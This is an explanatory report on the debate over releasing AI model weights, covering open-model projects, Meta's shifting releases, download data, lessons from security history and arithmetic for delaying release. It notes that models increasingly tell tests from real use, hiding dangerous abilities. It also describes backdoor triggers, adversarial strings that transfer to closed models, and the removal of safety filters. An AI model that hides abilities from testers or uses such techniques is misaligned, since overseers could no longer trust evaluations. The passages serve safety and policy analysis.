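Open models have become less transparent as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Through 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 the figure was about 39%. Because the study weights models by downloads, part of this fall reflects a change in what people wanted. Users moved from small models for classifying and searching text to chatbots and image generators, whose developers had more to lose by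 revealing their data.

### Volunteers, a public supercomputer and Ai2

In July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its API, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. They wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They had no money for computing, so they relied on capacity donated by Google's research cloud and later by the cloud company CoreWeave. Their first major release was the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and books. They trained two models on it, GPT-J in 2021 with 6 billion weights and GPT-NeoX in 2022 with 20 billion, and released both under licences that allow any use.

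EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, and it gradually turned to models designed for research. Its 2023 Pythia series had 16 models in eight sizes, with 154 checkpoints for each model. The models received their training data in the same order, so researchers could compare how a behaviour developed in small and large ones. The group became a non-profit institute that year.

BigScience, a year-long collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, began in May 2021 and brought together more than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, ethics, evaluation and law. The project had government support, including a computing grant worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. The researchers spent almost four months training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, one billion more than GPT-3,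 that could write in 46 human languages. BigScience released the weights and code in July 2022 and documented the data, but could share only part of it. BLOOM's licence bans certain harmful uses, and the Open Source Initiative judged that the model would probably meet its definition of open-source AI if BigScience changed those terms.

The most complete releases have come from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established. Ai2 employs its own staff, so it can keep producing new versions. The first OLMo models, in February 2024, had up to 7 billion weights. Ai2 published them with the 3 trillion tokens of training text, the training and evaluation code, the logs and more than 500 checkpoints per model. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for this work, which is a large sum for academic research but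 small compared with what the leading companies spend. Ai2 released OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion weights, in November 2025.

None of these projects matched the best closed models of its time, and publishing the data brought legal trouble. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate website, and its host removed it in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Meta had named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model, and authors cited this when they sued the company in July 2023. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, did not list the model's data sources. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, argued in 2025 that copyright lawsuits had barely changed which data companies use but had made them much less open about it.

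### Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss

Companies eventually released much stronger models than the non-profits could afford to train. Meta announced Llama in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights, to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train such models. To prevent misuse, it licensed Llama only for non-commercial research and sent the weights only to applicants it had approved. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning one to follow instructions.

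Meta then chose to release its models openly. From July 2023, anyone could download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost its competitors. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on another company's closed platform, as it already did on Apple's phones, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

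Mistral, a French start-up whose founders came from Meta and DeepMind, posted its first model in September 2023 as a bare download link, with a licence that allowed any use. Within months it was also selling access to a closed model, Mistral Large, and it has offered both open and closed models ever since. Lambert (2026) noted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* on 17 October 2026 that Mistral had just announced Mistral Large 4 but had not yet released the weights.

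DeepSeek went further in January 2025, when it released the weights of R1 under a licence that permits almost any use, including training other models on the outputs, and described the training method in detail. It withheld the data and the training code. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage in a fast-moving field and that publishing helps to attract talented people.

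Other Chinese developers have similar commercial reasons for releasing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which low prices and public weights bring in users, whose improvements make the models more attractive to the next users. Sharing also helps Chinese laboratories keep up despite having fewer advanced chips. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, found that these companies were trying various ways to earn money from open models and that nobody yet knew which would last.

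Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025, after a delay for more safety tests, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman wanted people around the world to build on American technology. Two days later OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-5, without releasing its weights.

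### Meta's reversals

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta reorganised its AI research. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns. He said Meta would therefore have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

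Meta's new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Selected partners could try it through an API, and everyone else could use it only in Meta's products. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it harder to get than rivals' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions, but The Next Web (2026) doubted that the closure was temporary and argued that Meta, now trying to catch up, did not want to give competitors its technical advances.

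Four months later Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 6,500-word essay and warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta had distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. Its licence is permissive, according to Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then the company's most advanced model, and to let an independent board approve the safety criteria for releases. He attributed the gap in open releases to the time it had taken to get the new laboratory running.

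Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026, but by then it had better models. It had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether the model would be opened. A few days before the October release, it had also introduced Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

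Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. At eight bits per weight, the file is 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two high-end desktop computers. Meta gave this version extra safety training because users would run it without Meta's filters. Meta found that the model met the company's release thresholds and published detailed results, but it put the weights online before the full evaluation report.

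Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. According to Lambert, who follows open models closely, products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue needs a separate agreement to deploy the model in its products, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. Under the G7's definitions, Muse Spark Open is therefore "Weights Available" rather than "Open Weights".

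### Commercial and safety motives

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 seems to have been sincere, since a company that wanted only to protect a product would hardly have released the model eventually. Commercial motives explain most later decisions at least as well as safety does. OpenAI listed revenue among its reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API, Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4, and the reported publication delays at DeepMind mainly protected Google's position.

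Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because the same decision often serves both. If OpenAI had published how it trained GPT-4, its competitors could have caught up sooner, which would have cost OpenAI money but might also have increased the pressure on every company to release models before testing them properly. Meta's choices in October 2026 are just as ambiguous. It released an older model and kept its best one closed, which protects sales but is also what a cautious developer would do, since an older model adds less to what attackers can already get.

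The details of a release can be better evidence of a company's motives than the timing. Extra safety training costs money and makes a model slightly less attractive to some users, so it is evidence that Meta took misuse seriously. A revenue threshold in a licence does nothing for safety, which suggests a commercial motive. Companies that release open models have mixed motives too, since Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all expect to gain from wide use of their models. But selfish motives can lead to a safe decision and idealism to a dangerous one, so a company's motives don't determine whether a given model should be open.

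### How supply moved from American to Chinese developers

While Meta was changing course, Chinese companies became the main suppliers of open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. The table gives their cumulative downloads since November 2023.

| Developer's home | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
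|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China overtook the United States in model downloads in late July 2025, and its models accounted for about 62% of all downloads in those twelve months. Most were of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which had 942 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Llama.

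Downloads are a noisy measure. A testing program may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves a large model to millions of people may download it only once. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, where Qwen is strongest. Derivatives, the new models that people make by fine-tuning existing ones, are better evidence of real use because making them takes work, and they show the same change. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Europe's share, which had reached 58% in January 2024 thanks to Mistral, fell to 4%.

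Longpre and colleagues also found that China had passed the United States, but by a much smaller margin. Among models less than a year old, China had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and the United States had 15.8%. Their study covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators. It has a separate category for volunteers and online groups who adapt or repackage other people's models, and this category had more than half of the downloads. China's dominance is therefore clearest among the original language models that others build on.

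American developers lost ground partly because they offered less. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Llama was still the most downloaded Western family at the end of 2025, although Meta had stopped updating it. When American companies did release good models, people used them. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were getting about as many downloads a month as all of DeepSeek's models combined, and Lambert and Brand found that the larger one had many times more downloads than was typical for its size. But Qwen was already gaining on Llama in 2024, when Meta was still releasing strong open models, so Meta's withdrawal can't be the whole explanation.

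By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one before October 2026. Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, then roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. By that time, researchers had come to depend on the Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists name in their papers. Among papers that used a single family of open-weight models, 60.5% used a Chinese one, and nearly half used Qwen. Qwen also appeared in 62.1% of the 2026 papers that compared several families.

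## The case that safety research needs open models

Scientists can build on Qwen only because Alibaba lets them download it, and many researchers think AI safety depends on this kind of access. They argue that a model becomes safer when outsiders can examine its inner workings, find its flaws and check one another's results. Supporters made this case in a public statement in 2023, at a conference in 2024 and in an industry letter in July 2026. Much of their argument comes from computer security, where experts have long preferred published designs to secret ones.

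### The joint statement and the Columbia Convening

The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, coordinated it with Columbia University. Its signatories called the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI models could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted investment in openness to support independent research, help regulators monitor large AI systems and make it easier for new developers to enter the field.

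The signatories numbered 1,821, including Yann LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. They conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They also acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing the weights of every model.

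In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out its conclusions. François and colleagues regard safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model, because a model that works well in one product can do harm in another. For example, speech-to-text tools that hospitals used to record consultations sometimes added medical treatments that nobody had mentioned. François and colleagues think the debate about openness concentrates on malicious users and neglects harm from well-meaning developers who use unsuitable models. Those developers need to be able to inspect and adjust the models they use.

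The proceedings also describe a disadvantage of open models. Closed models usually come with content filters, while people who deploy an open model have to find or build their own, and the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. The proceedings deal mainly with accidents and with misuse by people of limited skill. They leave out determined, experienced attackers, so they don't show how much such attackers would gain from a very capable open model.

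### Who signed the July 2026 letter

Businesses led the third effort. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft organised the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and American leadership, and only two of its ten paragraphs deal mainly with safety. In those two, Nvidia and the other signatories suggest that openness could be among the best ways to make AI safe and secure.

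The first 25 signatories of the open letter included model developers such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), points out that these two investors also founded another signatory, the lobby group American Innovators Network.

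OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the call for U.S. support for open-weight models. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI joined within a day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had joined Nvidia and Microsoft, including Google, Amazon, EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic did not sign, and PPC Land reports that it disputed the claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

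Many signatories stood to gain from open models. For the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, described several of their interests:

- Nvidia sells more chips when more developers run models. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI* adds that customers who pay nothing for a model have more money left for hardware.
- Microsoft rents out computers to run open models, which also makes it less dependent on OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake.
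- Meta can weaken its closed rivals by giving away something they charge for.
- Venture capital firms invest in start-ups that could not afford to train large models themselves.

Nvidia also planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has interests too. But the number of corporate signatures is weak evidence about safety, since a company could sign just because it wanted cheap models. OpenAI and Google also gave up nothing by signing, because the letter calls for government action and doesn't require its signatories to release anything.

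### What outside researchers can do with the weights

Developers miss flaws in their own products and have commercial reasons not to publicise the ones they find. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The products got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but one got it wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

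Buolamwini and Raji both signed the 2023 statement, and their work is good evidence that outside scrutiny makes products better. But they only had to submit photographs and record the answers. The case for releasing weights therefore depends on flaws that outsiders can't find by querying a model.

A hidden trigger is one example. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of five tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences is

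100,000⁵ = 10²⁵.

A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 300 billion years. Someone with the weights can instead look for unusual activity inside the model, or calculate which changes to a prompt make the suspicious behaviour more likely. These methods may still fail, but ordinary API users can't try them. François and colleagues mention Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models. It breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes recognise.

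François and colleagues also complain that some hosted services, including GPT-4's, did not give developers the probabilities they needed to evaluate content filters properly. Suppose a filter scores four messages by how likely they are to be threats. Two real threats score 0.9 and 0.6, a joke scores 0.7 and a recipe scores 0.2. If the filter blocks everything above 0.8, all the messages it blocks are threats (100% precision), but it catches only half the threats (50% recall). If it blocks everything above 0.5, it catches both threats but also blocks the joke, so precision falls to 67%. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off by weighting the precision at each step by the additional recall:

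0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.83

A service that returns only "block" or "allow" shows the result for a single cutoff, so outsiders can't calculate this figure or tell whether a different cutoff would suit a school or a hospital better. The provider could fix this by returning the scores. Better APIs would therefore give researchers some of what they lack without access to the weights.

Researchers also need to be able to repeat one another's experiments. In March 2023 OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied for access. A downloaded model doesn't change or disappear, so another group can run the same test on it years later. This stability also helps companies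 that build products, since an unexpected update to a hosted model can create new risks, as François and colleagues note.

Researchers who need a company's permission to study its product also can't be fully independent of the company. The Dutch chip maker NXP sold the Mifare Classic, a card that London and the Netherlands used for public transport, and kept the card's cipher secret. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University worked out the cipher and showed that they could clone the cards. NXP asked a court to stop them from publishing, and the court refused. The researchers could do the work because anyone could buy a card. If the cipher had run only on NXP's own computers, the company could have closed their accounts. Even if a developer threatens no one, researchers who hope for early access to its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

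The letter's signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one provider has a security breach or decides to refuse certain requests, all its customers are affected at once. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, which said it had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against an intrusion because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

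But open models can create the same kind of dependence. Since most new derivatives start from Qwen, a flaw in it could pass into many of them. Alibaba could not fix those copies remotely, whereas the provider of a closed model could fix its own service. But the people running the copies would not have to wait for Alibaba to fix them, and nobody could cut off their access.

### Published ciphers and reported flaws

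The preference for open review goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who proposed six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that a cipher must remain safe even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short secret that the users choose, has to stay private. If an enemy learns the key, the users can pick another in minutes, but replacing the system takes years.

NXP broke this rule with the Mifare card, and the failure was expensive because so many cards were already in use. The US standards institute, NIST, followed the rule when it chose a new encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs. In 1998 it published the 15 that qualified, and teams tried to break one another's entries. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Anyone can read how it works, and nobody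 has found a practical way to break it.

Security researchers developed a related custom for disclosing software flaws. In the 1990s many companies ignored private warnings, so some researchers began to publish the flaws they found. Most now tell the developer first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to act and time to release a fix before attackers learn the details.

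This tradition supports outside review of AI, but it does not straightforwardly support releasing weights. Fabien Petitcolas, a computer scientist who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that the principle requires designers to assume the enemy has the design, but doesn't necessarily require anyone to publish it. For AI, this means a safeguard should work even if attackers know how it works. A developer can publish the design of the filters around a hosted model and still control the computers they run on. Once the weights are public, the developer has no equivalent of a secret key, and refusals trained into the model have to withstand an attacker who can change any of the weights.

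Cryptographers also had about two years to attack the candidate ciphers before NIST chose one, and nobody's secrets depended on the losing designs. But when a developer releases weights, reviewers and attackers get them on the same day. OpenAI tried to create a review period by releasing GPT-2 in stages, but few developers have done the same since.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. A version released in March 2012 added a "heartbeat", a short message that lets one computer check whether the other is still connected. The sender includes some text and states its length, and the receiver returns the text. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords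 or encryption keys. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues later estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable to this bug, known as Heartbleed.

Anyone could have read OpenSSL's faulty code, but nobody reported the flaw for two years. The project had one full-time programmer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Publishing the code didn't fund its review, and large technology companies began to fund the project only after the flaw became public. Open models could have the same problem, because a model can be downloaded millions of times without many people studying its safety.

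Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, eventually found Heartbleed independently. Mehta was checking the code line by line, while the engineers used an automated tool that sends unusual messages to a program and checks how it responds. The engineers' method would also have worked on closed software, so Heartbleed is evidence for the value of both published code and outside testing.

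Most versions of Linux include xz, a compression program that a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a co-maintainer, while other accounts pressed Collin to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in test files that people can't read as text. Part of the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so anyone who checked only the project's public code history would have missed that part.

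Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the most widely used stable versions of Linux. This was a success for openness, because Freund did not work on xz and needed nobody's permission to examine it. It was also lucky, since public review of the source code had missed the backdoor and Freund began investigating only because the program behaved oddly.

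People who review an open model have to work much as Freund did, because nobody can tell what its weights do by reading them, just as nobody could with the test files in xz. The column in 虎嗅网 makes this objection to the industry letter. Open-source software is supposed to be safer because people can read it, but open weights at most let people test the model. Testing is still a valuable way to find flaws, especially when researchers can also record what happens inside the model, but it can't prove that none remain.

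### Fixing a flaw and recalling an ability

OpenSSL's programmers released a fix on the day they announced Heartbleed, and Linux distributors quickly replaced the backdoored version of xz with an older one. The people running the software were the potential victims, so they had a strong reason to install the safe version, although some did so slowly.

The developer of an open model can also publish a corrected version, but whether this helps depends on whom the problem harms. Hospitals will want the corrected version of a model that makes up medical treatments, but someone who wants to break into computers will keep the old version of a model that is good at it. The comparison with open-source software therefore works well for flaws that hurt the people who run a model, and badly for abilities that those people could use against others. François and colleagues mostly discuss the first kind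 of problem, where their case is strong.

Publishing a model also differs from publishing security software such as OpenSSL. OpenSSL's code is a defence, and an attacker who studies it gains little unless it contains a mistake. A model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software is useful to an attacker even when it works exactly as its developer intended.

Security researchers publish tools that attackers can use, such as programs that scan a network for known weaknesses. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which said that most security experts think such tools help defenders more than they do harm, partly because attackers will often get similar ones anyway. This argument about marginal risk is persuasive for a model that is no more capable than those already available for download, but much less so for the first open model with a dangerous new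 ability.

Publishing a defence is usually less risky than publishing a capable model. Many of the measures François and colleagues propose are defences, including better content filters, safety tests in more languages and protections for AI agents. Companies with closed models could share all of these without releasing any weights. But some defences are part of the model itself, such as training meant to make refusals hard to remove. Outsiders can test such training properly only if they can change the weights and see whether the refusals survive. They need an open model with the defence built in, though it doesn't have to be the most capable model available.

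## The case for limits on releasing the most capable models

Many people who want limits on open release accept that open models help safety research. They would leave most models alone and restrict only those that could help someone cause a disaster. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this case in 2023 in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They borrowed a rough threshold for extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They thought that the models of the time were arguably not yet capable of harm on that scale, but that the next generation might be.

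### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

The worry predates today's language models. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined what would happen if AI developers promptly released all their source code and published their ideas freely. Bostrom expected this to do good at first, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was more concerned about the period just before someone builds superintelligence. By then, developers must know how to make such a system do what they intend, and society must ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

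If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader will probably be only slightly ahead. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test, and that nobody can start on until the rest of the system works. A laboratory with a year's lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. In a close race, a laboratory could also lose its lead by choosing a safe system that runs more slowly than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

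Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they can measure, so outside criticism may help safety work more than it helps the rest of AI development. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. A project could start open and close later, much as OpenAI did, but he noted that a developer who keeps that option can't credibly promise to share the final result.

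The argument about racing applies better to papers and code than to weights. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was among the early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that these critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete at the frontier. People who download a model today can use it, but they need enormous computing power to build a better one. DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, which came without weights, helped competitors more directly than many open models do. The case against releasing weights therefore depends mainly on what people might do with the model itself.

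### What a developer gives up with the weights

Bostrom's paper contains an argument about misuse as well. He imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism but extremely expensive to protect against one. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely it is that one of them will release it, whether by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With 1,000 groups it is

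1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Publishing the weights of a model that could help with such work might increase the number of groups in this way. The developer couldn't take the model back or see who was using it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through an API can inspect their training data, but nobody can check what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers.

The developer also could not keep its safeguards in place. Seger and colleagues report that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning a model takes more skill, about what a graduate machine learning course teaches, but costs far less than building one. They estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt costs at most six cents. Someone who wants to attack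 a power grid may need only a few good answers, which would cost very little.

An open model can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey requests they would normally refuse. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. Criminals could use this method, but the companies learned of the weakness from researchers who had open models to work with, so the finding supports both sides of the debate.

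Some of the best evidence that safeguards matter comes from AI developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Publishing the weights would let users try to remove those protections. Because the tests only failed to rule out the danger, they support caution more than any particular estimate of the risk.

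Losing these controls matters less if defenders can respond quickly. To judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, Seger and colleagues use a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which asks:

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- whether they can understand and apply it;
- how many more people will work on defences after publication;
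- whether a complete fix exists;
- how easily that fix can spread.

By these measures, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because attackers might well have found it anyway and a patch usually fixes it completely. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the balance will shift towards attackers as AI models become more capable. Some dangers have no quick fix. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, and that a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed, and Amodei wants tests to settle the question.

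### A decision that nobody can reverse

A developer doesn't have to think a disaster likely to have a good reason to wait. Suppose that releasing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods but carries a chance p of causing 500 units of harm. The developer can release the model now or wait one period, which reveals whether it is dangerous. On average, releasing it now is worth

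10 + 10 − 500p = 20 − 500p.

A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second it releases the model only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth

10 × (1 − p).

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 9.9 |
| 3% | 5 | 9.7 |
| 5% | −5 | 9.5 |

The two choices are equally good when p is 1/49, or about 2%. Above 4%, immediate release does more harm than good on average. Between 2% and 4%, waiting is better even though immediate release does more good than harm on average, because the developer can use what it learns by waiting. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*.

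Waiting is so valuable here because nobody can undo the release. Suppose instead that the developer offers the model only through an API and can shut it down after one period if it proves dangerous, by which time it has done 50 units of harm rather than 500. With p at 5%, launching at once is worth

10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 17,

compared with 9.5 for waiting. The same uncertainty can therefore justify launching a closed model now and delaying an open one.

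An API can also reduce the benefit lost during the delay. Suppose hosted access provides 6 of the 10 units of benefit and does no harm while the developer decides whether to release the weights. With p at 1%, waiting is then worth 6 + 9.9 = 15.9, slightly more than the 15 from immediate open release. This result depends heavily on how well a hosted model can replace an open one.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of p for a new model. Two people who accept the same reasoning can still disagree about a release because one puts p at 1% and the other at 5%, or because they differ on how bad the harm would be. The example also assumes that the harm depends on this developer's decision. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, waiting loses some of the benefit and prevents little of the harm.

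One company's restraint may achieve little if another openly releases a similarly capable model, which is why many supporters of limits want common standards or laws. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes a real case. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks, though these don't measure the ability to make weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous.

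### What a delay can teach

Supporters of open models can accept the arithmetic and still object that waiting teaches little if outsiders can't study the model. Suppose that a period of testing catches a dangerous model with probability q, and that the developer releases any model that passes. Waiting is then worth

10 × (1 − p) − 490 × p × (1 − q),

where 490 is the 500 units of harm minus the 10 units of benefit from a dangerous model that gets through. With p at 3%, perfect testing makes waiting worth 9.7, as before. If the tests catch nothing, waiting and then releasing is worth −5, and the developer would have done better to release the model at once, for 5. The tests have to catch a dangerous model at least 68% of the time for the delay to be worthwhile.

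There are reasons to doubt that limits on release would work. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can more easily miss a dangerous ability. Restrictions could also deprive outside researchers of the models they learn from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

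Economists have studied the similar question of how fast society should adopt AI in general. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about the risks over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology gradually. Firms won't choose the best pace on their own if other people bear some of the damage. But *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the best pace depends on how regulators learn. If they can discover harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

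Gans's argument is a good reason to put a model to use, but a weaker reason to publish its weights. He finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it, and it is much easier to stop using a hosted model than to recall an open one. A widely used closed model could also teach regulators about most of the harms on that list. But specialists can test before release whether a model can help make a virus, and waiting for someone to try would be reckless. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended small-scale experiments that identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

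A useful delay would give outsiders access to the model before its public release. Seger and colleagues suggest letting independently chosen auditors download a model or use a special research API, and paying people who report safety problems. They also favour releasing models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They recommend keeping some highly capable models closed "at least initially", until society has better defences or developers have better safeguards.

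### Testing, tiers or waiting for a first disaster

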